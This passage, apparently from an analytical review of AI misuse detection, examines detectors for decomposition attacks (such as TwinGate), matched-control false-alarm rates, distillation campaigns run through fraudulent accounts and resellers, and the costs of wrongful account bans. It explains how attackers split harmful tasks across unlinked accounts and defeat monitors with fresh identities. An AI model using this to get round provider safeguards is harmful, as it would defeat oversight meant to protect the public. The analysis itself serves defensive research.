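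The legitimate windows were also easier to recognise than real traffic. Liu and colleagues drew them at random from the same fixed collection as the past requests, so the mix of topics never changed from week to week. When Khilar ran an adapted version of their detector on real weeks, with a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%. The adapted version caught 60% of the maths campaigns, compared with 93% for the plain version of Khilar's own detector. Liu and colleagues warn that traffic may drift and recommend regular recalibration.

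A lower threshold makes the test more sensitive to small attacks. On five of the combinations, lowering it from the 95% to the 90% level raised recall from 74.4% to 83.6% when attackers sent 5% of the requests. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.0% to 1.6%, which would mean about 11 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily requests, or about 670 windows.

Calibration also fails if the past requests contain undetected attacks. When attackers sent 1% of the past requests, the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.1%, but recall at an attacker share of 5% fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When attackers sent 5% of the past requests, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows, because a window without an attack now looked unusual. Neither problem would be obvious to a provider that believed its records were clean.

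Even when an alarm from this test is correct, most of the requests it flags come from legitimate users. If attackers sent 10% of the requests in a window, the other 90% came from people who happened to use the service at the same time, and the alarm does not show which requests came from attackers. A provider that restricted every account in the window would have to identify the attackers some other way before it could lift the restrictions on everyone else.

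## Testing detectors on legitimate users who need the same help as attackers

Khilar's detector reacts to unusual topics, so it can't distinguish a customer who tests a model from someone who copies it. TwinGate, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to group requests by purpose instead. It is meant to catch attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and send them from accounts that the provider can't connect. In the researchers' example, someone who wants to burn down a house for the insurance money asks how overloaded circuits cause fires, why old wiring is dangerous and how electrical cords react to heat. A home inspector might have legitimate reasons to ask the same questions.

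### How TwinGate learns to group by purpose

Pieces of one task often have little in common on the surface, so an ordinary encoder places them far apart. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder on thousands of harmful aims, which three language models had split into pieces. All the pieces of one aim carry the same label, whichever model wrote them, and so does the original, undivided request. For each harmful request, the training reduces

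loss = average over p of −log( exp(z·z_p / τ) / sum over j of exp(z·z_j / τ) ).

Here z is the request's embedding, p runs over the other requests with the same label, j runs over all other requests in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains two other requests. One is another piece of the same aim and has a similarity of 0.2 to the first request, and the other is legitimate and has a similarity of 0.6. The fraction is e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.31, so the loss is about 1.17. If training raises the first similarity to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22.

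Legitimate requests appear only in the denominator, so training moves harmful pieces away from them but doesn't pull legitimate requests towards one another. A detector that packed ordinary users' requests into tight groups would wrongly flag those groups as attacks. When the researchers trained a version that treated both kinds of request alike, its performance collapsed.

The undivided request links questions that might otherwise seem unrelated. A question about cords may have little in common with one about old wiring, but both relate to a request to burn down a house. The detector did much worse when the undivided requests were left out of training. The researchers excluded these requests from the test traffic because an attacker who splits a task never sends the whole of it.

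### When TwinGate refuses a request

TwinGate stores two embeddings of every request it has handled, one from the trained encoder and one from a second encoder that the training did not alter. It checks each new request in two steps:

1. It finds the most similar earlier request according to the unaltered encoder. If their similarity exceeds a first threshold, the new request gets the same verdict as the old one.
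2. Otherwise, it finds the most similar earlier request according to the trained encoder. If that similarity exceeds a second threshold, TwinGate refuses the new request. If not, it allows it.

The first step protects legitimate users only narrowly, because it recognises near-copies and does not check whether a match in the second step reflects only a shared topic. If the bank's support desk pastes one template all day, TwinGate gives every copy the same decision as the first message, so one mistaken refusal can block the whole desk. The step does not help two home inspectors who ask about old wiring in their own words.

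The second step doesn't check whether the earlier request was harmful. It relies on the trained encoder to keep legitimate requests apart, so that any close match is a sign of an attack. A single match is enough for a refusal. Sun and colleagues compared this rule with stricter ones, keeping the false-alarm rate below 0.2% of requests each time:

| Earlier matches needed | Recall (harmful aims) | Average position of the first refusal |
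|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

With the one-match rule, attackers whom TwinGate catches have already received between one and two answers. The first piece normally gets through because the memory contains nothing related to it.

### An easy set of legitimate users

Sun and colleagues chose both thresholds on a separate part of the data to maximize recall while keeping false alarms under a fixed limit. With these thresholds, recall was more than 76%, where an aim counts as caught if TwinGate refuses any of its pieces. The false-alarm rate of under 0.2% is measured over single requests.

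An earlier monitor, which reads a fixed window of recent requests, had nearly 100 times TwinGate's false-alarm rate at the same recall. The comparison is a little unfair because that monitor was meant for single conversations, and the test mixed requests from many users. TwinGate's false-alarm rate stayed near 0.2% even when an attacker planted misleading requests in its memory to get other people refused.

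The legitimate traffic consisted of about 600,000 single requests from public collections, such as coding and chat data, and about 250,000 larger tasks. The models that split the harmful aims also split these tasks, so TwinGate couldn't succeed just by recognising how those models split things. But the researchers first removed duplicates and every request that its source or a safety classifier had marked as potentially unsafe, and they didn't try to find legitimate users who needed the same help as the attackers. The 0.2% rate therefore applies to people with ordinary requests, and the rate for home inspectors could be far higher.

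The size of the memory may matter too. The test covered roughly a tenth of the study's 3.62 million requests, but a single graphics processor could hold six million. A provider that stored that many would probably see more chance matches and have to recalibrate.

### Two false-alarm rates instead of one

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues give matched controls a false-alarm rate of their own. Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao worked on both studies. In the new one, a matched control asks for the same piece of help as one of the attacker's requests, and all other legitimate requests are background. The overall false-alarm rate is

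overall rate = s × M + (1 − s) × G,

where s is the share of legitimate requests that are matched controls, M is the share of matched controls that the detector refuses, and G is the share of background requests that it refuses.

Suppose a service handles a million legitimate requests a week and 1% of them are matched controls. If the detector refuses 20% of those and no background requests, the overall false alarm rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.2%. A provider that looked only at this figure would be pleased, even though the detector refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 matched controls each week.

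The same effect appears in the study's own data. One detector refused 25.49% of matched controls. Its overall refusal rate for legitimate traffic was 1.27% in a test where matched controls made up 4.99% of that traffic. If they had made up 0.061% and the detector had refused them at the same rate, the overall rate would have been about 0.016%.

Sun and colleagues therefore require an acceptable detector to refuse at most 1% of matched controls and at most 0.5% of background requests. Either limit alone would be misleading. With some settings, TwinGate met the limit on matched controls but refused 43% to 63% of background requests. A safety classifier that reads one request at a time refused no matched controls but almost 0.5% of background requests, and it stopped no attacks.

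A detector can also seem to improve because it refuses more of everything. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested language models as defenders against fraud. Some models received a graph (a record of connections) as well as the text. Those models resisted fraud better, but they also refused 84% to 89% of benign conversations, compared with 36% for models that had only the text.

### Why identical records can't identify an attacker

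Separate false alarm rates show how often a detector wrongly flags matched controls, but a better detector might flag them less often. Sun and colleagues argue that what the provider can't observe limits this improvement. Suppose a harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C, and three accounts each ask for one of them.

1. The provider's records contain the requests, their order and timing, any links between accounts, and the detector's earlier decisions. They do not show what users do with the answers.
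2. In one possible world, a single attacker controls the three accounts and combines the answers. In another, three strangers each need one answer for their own work.
3. Both worlds can produce exactly the same records.
4. A detector's decision depends only on the records and perhaps on a random draw. Given the same records and the same draw, it decides the same way in both worlds.
5. If the detector allows all three requests, the attack succeeds in the first world. If it refuses any of them, it refuses an innocent stranger in the second.

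Therefore, no rule based on these records can distinguish between the worlds. A more capable model would not help, because its embeddings, summaries and suspicion scores all come from the same records. Draft answers to the requests would not help either. Khilar's bound from identical legitimate groups uses a similar step.

The argument depends on the third premise, that identical records are possible, but it doesn't require them to be common. If three accounts share a payment card and send their requests within a minute, the first world is much more likely than the second, and a detector can use that. The argument also doesn't apply to evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable linkage or a verified authorisation, although checking that evidence costs money, reduces privacy or restricts access.

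The difficulty also largely disappears when the attacker keeps all the pieces of an attack in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that can follow an AI agent's whole conversation. The best designs distinguished split-up attacks from benign counterparts with an AUC of 0.95.

### The price of stopping an attack

To calculate the downside of protection, Sun and colleagues assume that the detector always correctly identifies which piece each request is for. They also assume that the attacker requests each piece once, and that each request for a piece is equally likely to be the attacker's.

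Suppose a task needs three pieces, and legitimate users send 4, 10 and 25 requests for them. The attack fails if any piece is missing, so the cheapest defence is to refuse every request for the first piece. That stops the attacker at the cost of four matched controls. If the detector does this only half of the time, on the toss of a coin, the attack succeeds half of the time and the expected cost is two matched controls. In general,

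attack success = 1 − B / D,

until it reaches zero. B is the expected number of matched controls that the detector refuses, and D is the number it must refuse to stop every task with certainty. To find D, one takes the smallest number of matched controls for any piece of each task and adds these numbers up. In the example, D is 4 and B is 2, so attack success is 50%.

No detector can do better under these assumptions. If a piece has c matched controls and the attacker's request could be any of the c + 1 requests, a detector that refuses the attacker's request with probability r also refuses each of the others with probability r on average. The expected number of matched controls refused is c × r, which is lowest for the piece with the fewest matched controls.

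The researchers' data contain 91 tasks and 11,393 matched controls. D is 1,998, so complete protection requires refusing 1,998 matched controls, or 17.54% of them. The 1% limit allows only about 114 refusals, so attack success on the least protected task would be at least 1 − 114 / 1,998, or about 94%. A provider that cares only about how many tasks it stops can start with those that require the fewest refusals. Stopping a quarter of the tasks this way requires refusing 2.23% of matched controls.

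Percentages can mislead here as well. If each piece had only one matched control, D would be 91 instead of 1,998, and many fewer people would be harmed. But the share of matched controls the detector refused would rise to 24.93%.

The formula also assumes that each piece is useful for only one task. If tasks share pieces, one refusal can disrupt several tasks. When 80% of the pieces are shared, the rate required for complete protection falls from 17.54% to 13.41%, still far above the 1% limit.

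### Why regular customers reduce the price

The 17.54% figure applies when every legitimate user arrives through a new account with no visible history. At the other extreme, all matched controls for a piece come from one recognisable group that keeps returning, while the attacker uses new accounts. The detector can then pick one piece of each task, refuse the first request for it from any unfamiliar group, and allow that group's later requests. It therefore refuses one matched control per task, or 91 out of 11,393 (about 0.80%).

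Both cases fully protect against a single attempt, but the second does only about one twenty-second as much harm to legitimate users. The detector analyzes the requests equally well in both, so the difference comes only from who the legitimate users are. A bank's support desk that has used the same company account for years might lose one request. But a hospital's security specialist who opens an account on the day someone publishes a flaw looks just like the attacker, so this rule shifts the false alarms to new customers.

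Most services probably lie between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly divided legitimate users into groups in 800 different ways, limiting refusals to 1% of matched controls. Median attack success was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%. These divisions are not estimates of how real customers behave, because public collections of chatbot requests contain no reliable links between accounts.

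### Building matched controls

The theory gives the detector perfect understanding, so the researchers also tested practical detectors. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, each of which required between two and six pieces of code. After using nine for development, they kept a task only if it met these conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the whole task.
- A local model without safety training could not complete it alone.
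- Separate requests to a commercial service produced working code for every piece.
- The pieces worked when put together.

Of the remaining 491 tasks, 262 passed. The main collection contains the 91 tasks with at least ten matched controls for every piece.

The researchers made the matched controls by having language models rewrite the attacker's requests for harmless settings, with different organisations, styles and languages. They kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original. This is stricter than matching by topic, because the legitimate user receives code that does the same job as the attacker's.

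The researchers then pooled all the requests for each piece and repeatedly changed which of them counted as the attacker's. This rotation left the text, order and account labels unchanged, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning how attack requests happened to be worded.

Sun and colleagues grouped related tasks into families and set thresholds on families that they did not use for the final evaluation. The main evaluation covered 21 of the 91 tasks, with 2,491 matched controls. A further evaluation covered 23 tasks from 11 new families that they had not used for training or calibration.

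### What the detectors caught and refused

The table gives the results for one attempt per piece. None of the detectors refused more than 0.5% of background requests.

| Detector | Attacks that succeeded, main test | Matched controls refused, main test | Attacks that succeeded, new families | Matched controls refused, new families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.61% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
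| Safety classifier, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 99.01% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor of Brown and colleagues, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges a running summary | 97.64% | 0.64% | 2.54% | 64.73% |
| Model that also reads task descriptions | 94.44% | 1.38% | 48.60% | 19.04% |
| Model that judges neutral records of requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
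| Matcher for known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | 83.47% | 4.56% |
| Shared list with perfect recognition | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

In the main test, the best practical detector within both limits was the model that evaluates the newest request together with a running summary of related ones. It let 97.64% of attacks through. Three other detectors stopped 5% to 6% of attacks, but each refused more than 1% of matched controls.

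On the new families, the same model stopped nearly every attack but refused 64.73% of matched controls. It refused 79.50% of attackers' requests, not far above its rate for legitimate users, so it had not become much better at recognising attackers. An attack fails if any piece is missing, so even refusing requests at random can stop most attacks. If a detector randomly refused 65% of all requests, an attack that needed three pieces would succeed only 0.35³ ≈ 4% of the time.

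The problem was partly that the threshold did not suit the new tasks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a detector with a threshold set on one collection of conversations flagged all 120 conversations in a benign sample. After the researchers recalibrated the threshold on other data, the detector flagged no benign conversations.

For Sun and colleagues, recalibration helped much less. They chose thresholds in hindsight on the new families for every detector whose scores allowed it. With refusals of matched controls limited to 1%, the lowest attack success rate was 96.29%. Raising the limit to 10% lowered this to 60.25%, and it reached zero only when a detector refused 65.40% of matched controls.

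Five of eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the relevant pieces of code from ordinary background requests, with an AUC of 0.969 to 0.989. But the detectors failed to distinguish attackers from legitimate users who wanted the same piece. Across 1,381 combinations of detector and threshold on the new families, the median ratio of the refusal rate for attack requests to the rate for matched controls was 1.028. Given equal numbers of both, a detector with that ratio would refuse about 103 attack requests for every 100 legitimate requests it refused.

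The last row of the table is for a detector that always correctly identifies which piece of a task each request is for. It keeps a single list of the pieces already given out across the whole service, and refuses any request that would complete a task. If two strangers have already received A and B, it refuses a legitimate user who asks for C. A version with a separate list for each group of linked accounts refused no matched controls, but an attacker who used a new account for each piece always succeeded.

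The shared list also refuses more matched controls than necessary because it has to decide immediately. In one replay it refused 22.35% of them, although refusing 17.12% would have been enough if all the requests had been known in advance. Early in the week, a live detector can't identify which refusal will disrupt several tasks.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated that a detector with perfect recognition could stop every attack without refusing any legitimate user if it also had information about who would combine the answers. The refusals of legitimate users in the last row therefore come from missing information about users, and reading their requests better would not prevent them.

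### TwinGate and the agent monitor, adapted

The adapted versions of TwinGate and the agent monitor let every attack through because calibration gave them thresholds that block nothing. This shows only that the researchers found no useful setting for these versions within the two limits, and both versions differed considerably from the originals.

The adapted TwinGate received only the first 64 tokens (word fragments) of each request. A typical request had more than 1,300 tokens, so the encoders processed less than 5% of its text. The matched controls all began with the same opening, which took up more than half of those 64 tokens.

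Sun and colleagues then repaired this version by removing the shared text, allowing 512 tokens and searching the memory exactly. The AUC for telling relevant pieces from background requests rose from 0.47 to 0.78. The repaired version still had no useful threshold, because nearly every request had an earlier match with a similarity of at least 0.999. This is probably due in part to the test containing many rewritten versions of each request. Similarities might vary more on natural traffic, which could make a threshold useful.

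The original agent monitor grouped records of agents' work, while the adapted version received only requests. The adapted version's final decisions also came from a small language model, with about two billion parameters. After the researchers removed the shared text, that model gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests. Scores this uniform are no basis for judging whether grouping requests across accounts is useful, so this result is only weak evidence about the original monitor.

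### Shortened inputs and constructed requests

The shared opening caused problems for other detectors too. Every matched control began with the same 162 characters, which introduced a long passage of background information. Four detectors used a language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request. For 2,488 of the 2,491 matched controls in the main test, that excerpt ended before the actual request began.

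The opening also made it possible to tell which requests the researchers had constructed. The classifier based on word patterns distinguished the attacker's original requests from the matched controls with an AUC of 0.9999. When Sun and colleagues deleted the opening, that AUC fell to 0.49, about the level of chance, and the other scoring methods ended up between 0.49 and 0.54.

This repair supports the claim that the detectors could not tell attackers from matched controls by their requests. It gives less support to the refusal rates, since the figures in the table come from the shortened inputs. With the full text, the language models might recognise the relevant pieces more reliably and waste fewer refusals on other requests. The theory suggests that they would still have trouble deciding which user to refuse.

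A deeper objection is that rotating the roles ensures wording can't identify the attacker, so the test partly builds in the condition under which the theory predicts failure. Sun and colleagues reply that an attacker can choose any of the wordings. That is reasonable for a careful attacker, but a careless one may leave traces in the text, and the test doesn't measure whether a detector can find them.

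To check that their test could identify a working detector, the researchers also ran it in a more favourable setting. There, the classifier based on word patterns reduced attack success to 8.75%, and the matcher for known pieces reduced it to zero. Both detectors stayed within the 1% limit for matched controls. However, repeated attempts under new identities brought attack success back to almost 99% for both.

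Real matched controls might also behave differently from constructed ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined detectors of planted instructions, which often flag harmless texts about security. Extra training on 419 constructed examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar constructed texts but left most of those on texts from outside sources. If a provider trained its detector on rewritten requests like those of Sun and colleagues, a low false-alarm rate on more such requests would not show that real security specialists would avoid refusal.

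The tasks were also synthetic, and all involved programming. Automatic tests can confirm whether two requests for code produce the same help, which would be much harder for advice about fraud or chemistry. The selection removed 229 of the 491 tasks because some of the code failed. The 97.64% is therefore the success rate for attacks that already work without a detector, and an attacker with an untested plan would fail more often.

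The number of matched controls was also partly the researchers' choice. Each piece of code in the main collection had between 10 and 53, because they discarded any task that included a piece with fewer than 10. Refusing to write code that specialised malware needs might inconvenience very few people if hardly anyone else wants it, but doing the same for an ordinary function that thousands of programmers request every day would mean thousands of refusals.

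## How AI companies act on linked accounts, and what a wrong flag costs

The detectors in the previous section had little information besides the requests. A company also has payment records, internet addresses and technical data about each request. Linking accounts through these data can identify the people behind a campaign, but it can also connect unrelated people. Companies that act on these links often close accounts, so a mistake can harm a user much more than a refused answer would.

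### How Anthropic traced three campaigns

According to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies ran campaigns through the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it described in February 2026. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

Some of the evidence came from the requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Any customer might write such a prompt. It looked suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all targeted the same narrow skill.

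The rest of the evidence came from linking accounts to one another and to the companies. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and metadata from their requests identified individual researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

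Some of these signals are much weaker than others. Accounts at a bank's support desk also share a payment method and get busy at the same time, and many legitimate developers try a new model on the day it comes out. Evidence linking accounts to named employees of a competitor is harder to explain innocently, but the post doesn't include the underlying data, so outsiders can't check it. In *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of illicit Claude copying*, Mitchell (2026) reported the accusations without a reply from any of the three companies.

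OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts and connected them with the Burke Institute's website, which it said carried dozens of articles under the wrong authors' names. The institute responded by rejecting the idea that it was not a legitimate think tank, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's reporters could check part of the story, and they found a listed author who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Nobody outside Anthropic can check claims this way when the data is held only by Anthropic.

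### Campaigns that carry other people's requests

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further distillation by seven Chinese AI developers. It gives enough figures to estimate how much each account sent in four of the operations.

| Operation | Period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, with a fixed prompt | Peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
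| Zhipu, cleaning copied reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' conversations | 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between tags before answering. A provider that knows the wording can search for it. A developer might also ask a model to show its reasoning, but thousands of unrelated developers are very unlikely to use identical wording.

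Moonshot's requests had no such signature because real people wrote them. Its customers believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model, but the company passed their questions to Claude and displayed Claude's answers. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company. Khilar warns that a detector that looks only at requests may miss such a campaign. Linking the accounts can still expose them, but that doesn't make the people who wrote the questions attackers.

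Anthropic says it disrupted these campaigns, but doesn't say what happened to the customers. Moonshot could presumably answer them with Kimi, so they might notice only a change in quality. Customers of a reseller could lose more. In a separate case, Anthropic found one account that a reseller had opened to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Closing such an account also cuts off the other customers, whatever they were asking about. They may have paid in advance, and they have no account of their own whose closure they could appeal.

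Some of these customers know they are evading a ban on use from their country, while others may think they have bought ordinary access. Fraudsters also use login details stolen from legitimate companies. If a provider closes an account because of what a thief did with it, the company that was robbed also loses its access.

The number of false alarms depends on whether one counts accounts or people. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts were fraudulent, so a detector that flagged all of them would have been right about each account, even though many of the people whose requests passed through them had done nothing wrong.

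Shared resellers also make it harder to tell who runs a campaign. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same reseller services. Anthropic says it therefore tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of just banning accounts one by one.

Neither the February post nor the distillation section of the September report gives a false-alarm rate, and the earlier figure of less than 0.1% has no stated unit.

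### Many people behind one address

A shared internet address is weak evidence that accounts are connected when many people use it. Suppose 1,000 phone users share one public address and 2% of them use the same chatbot. If the provider bans one of them for phishing and then closes every account linked to that address, it also closes about 20 innocent accounts. Students face the same problem at a university that sends its campus traffic through a few addresses.

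Limits on requests per address can affect these users even if none of them does anything wrong. If a website allows 100 requests an hour from one address, 40 people sharing that address will exceed the limit if each sends five. Giotsas (2025) reports, in slides from July, that addresses shared through mobile and broadband operators send 16 times as many requests as addresses that aren't shared. This may largely explain why, as described earlier, Cloudflare's customers restricted shared addresses three times as often as others.

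To make that comparison, Giotsas and Fayed first had to find out which addresses were shared, since no request carries that information. They collected known examples in three ways:

- They traced the route from more than 9,000 measurement devices to the public internet and looked for an extra layer of address sharing.
- They searched public address records for terms that operators use for sharing equipment, and checked these against reports about the operators.
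- They collected the addresses of VPNs and proxies, services that pass on other people's traffic, from public directories and by subscribing to several VPNs.

This produced more than 200,000 addresses that operators shared among customers, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and proxies, and almost 900,000 that were not shared on a large scale. The researchers trained a classifier on 70% of the addresses and tested it on the rest, keeping neighbouring addresses in the same set. It classified 98% correctly.

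The most useful clue that many people shared an address was the variety in its traffic. A thousand strangers use different devices and visit unrelated websites, while a scanning program on a rented server may send as many requests with little variety. A provider could use this clue to relax limits on shared addresses. It might be less accurate for operators whose records give no hint of sharing, because the known examples came partly from records that did.

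More lenient treatment of shared addresses would also help some attackers. Most of the classifier's errors involved VPN or proxy addresses that it mislabelled as shared by an operator's customers, often because ordinary broadband users had neighbouring addresses. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, which send traffic through household connections. Such accounts would be harder to link if a provider never counted a shared address as evidence.

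The study measured limits on websites, not account bans by AI companies, and it did not count how many people those limits affected. Affected people who complain may not find anyone who can correct the mistake. A network operator, Müller Aguilar (2025), reported that for about a month his users had faced tests to prove they were human. Cloudflare sent him to the websites, including OpenAI's, and the websites' support staff sent him back.

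A link to a banned account can also affect someone who has never been banned. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a ChatGPT user who said in November 2026 that OpenAI had banned him over a supposed link to a closed account and rejected his appeal about an hour later. Other users blamed VPN servers in several countries for their bans. OpenAI had not explained the complaints, so it is unclear how many of these bans were mistakes.

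### What users have lost

The mildest consequence of a wrong flag is a refused answer. In February 2026, OpenAI warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its classifiers. By August, the filters on its ordinary models blocked most cybersecurity prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). An experienced researcher who is refused may lose only the time needed to find the answer elsewhere, but even a short delay can matter during an attack.

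A provider may also limit a user to weaker models. Anthropic's September report describes an influenza researcher whose work alarmed the company. Anthropic's classifiers block high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher did all the work on two weaker ones, which helped mostly with clerical tasks. A biologist asking similar questions to develop a vaccine would probably face the same limit.

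A suspended user also loses access to everything stored in the account. Mint reported that the payments company Belo lost its conversation histories and its connections to other software until Anthropic restored them. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but moving there would have meant losing the histories and rebuilding the connections. Anthropic apologised after investigating Belo's appeal.

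An agricultural business described a similar ban in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. Its administrators could no longer see usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses too. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused it. Without an explanation, they did not know what to avoid if they got the accounts back. A mistaken ban could therefore discourage legitimate work even after it was reversed.

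Security researchers can lose access to the tools they use to find and fix flaws. A researcher who goes by log4j said OpenAI disabled his account for "Cyber Abuse" after he published posts about gaining control of a Samsung television to study what data it collected. He denied using OpenAI's services to find or exploit the television's flaw. OpenAI had not confirmed the reason by October 28, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, so this isn't a confirmed mistake.

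On June 5, 2026, OpenAI confirmed in its status updates that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. IsDown (2026) has a copy of the updates, which don't include the number of accounts affected. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) lists the incident as minor and gives its length as two hours and 42 minutes.

### Why reinstatements understate errors

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it grants. The table combines the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

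| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals granted | Granted, share of appeals | Granted, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

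In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and granted almost 25 times as many appeals. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more generous, or it may have banned different kinds of accounts. The totals don't show which of these happened or how many bans resulted from comparing or linking users.

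Someone might conclude from the last column that only 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. That would be true only if every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers decided every case correctly. If reviewers never reinstate an attacker, then

wrong bans = appeals granted / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed).

Suppose half of the wrongly banned users appeal and 70% of them succeed. The 42,000 successful appeals would imply 42,000 / (0.5 × 0.7) = 120,000 wrong bans, or about 1% of the total. If only 10% appeal and half of them succeed, there would be 840,000 wrong bans, or more than 7%. These shares are invented, since nobody outside the company can measure them, but they show that the number of reinstatements is a poor guide to the number of wrong bans.

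Applying the 10.6% success rate to everyone would also be a mistake, because people who believe they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal than people who opened thousands of fraudulent accounts. Doing so would give about 1.2 million wrong bans. Some attackers may also appeal successfully, which would make the estimates above too high.

People have ordinary reasons not to appeal. A student who used a chatbot for one assignment may switch to another, and a reseller's customer has no account to appeal for. A company may also correct mistakes without waiting for appeals, as OpenAI did in June, and those corrections might not appear in appeal statistics.

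Even a perfect count of wrong bans would not give the false-alarm rate, because Anthropic's tables don't include the number of legitimate accounts.

### Human review and appeals

A human reviewer can notice that sixty linked accounts belong to a payments company, or ask an account holder what the work is for. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who study suspicious activity and try to identify who is behind it before the company bans the accounts. It would be hard to do this before every ban.

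The 398,000 appeals in early 2026 amount to about 2,200 a day. If each took ten minutes, Anthropic would need about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at the same speed would take about 1,300 people. Employees also have to read customers' conversations to review a case, and attackers can continue until the reviewer decides. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign could have made almost a million more exchanges during an eight-hour delay.

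Reviewers make mistakes too, partly because they may have no more evidence of a user's purpose than the detector had. A company can give them more time or have a second person check the decision, but both cost money and delay other cases.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) wrote that after a mass error, OpenAI restored the accounts of users who hadn't appealed, but not those of users who had appealed immediately and lost. An OpenAI staff member replied that the company had banned Madbaron's account a day before that error and that a specialised team had manually reviewed the case. The staff member also confirmed that support staff can't reverse a final decision or start a second review. Under this rule, an incorrect final decision would be permanent, even if the one in this case was correct.

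Public attention may also affect how quickly a company responds. Belo's technology chief got the company's accounts back after his complaint spread widely online. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, regained access within hours of posting about his ban, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. The agricultural business contacted an Anthropic employee who had joined the online discussion about Belo, but said it received no answer. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if appeals work best for people with large audiences, most users would be at a disadvantage.

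### Responses short of a ban

Before closing an account, a provider can refuse a single request, limit how many requests the user may send, or ask for proof of identity. Anthropic says in its September report that its systems can require verification when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. An honest customer can pass this check without proving what every request was for. But an attacker may use someone else's identity, and a legitimate user may lack suitable documents or be unwilling to share them.

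Identity checks had already reached some ordinary users. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026) preserves an Anthropic notice saying that people might have to verify their identity when they used certain capabilities. A provider that checks everyone who wants a capability doesn't need to decide who looks suspicious, but all of those people lose some time and privacy.

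Companies can also change a model to make copying it less worthwhile, without flagging anyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training another model. With Fable 5.1, one of its models, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its developer service from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Attackers used such edits to extract that reasoning, but the restriction also stops developers with new accounts from correcting an earlier message for ordinary reasons.

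The cost rule explained earlier justifies a lower threshold when the response is milder, so a provider that replaces bans with identity checks may interrupt more legitimate users than before. Whether legitimate users are better off overall depends on how many more of them the provider interrupts and how easily they can pass the check.

### Who can get verified access

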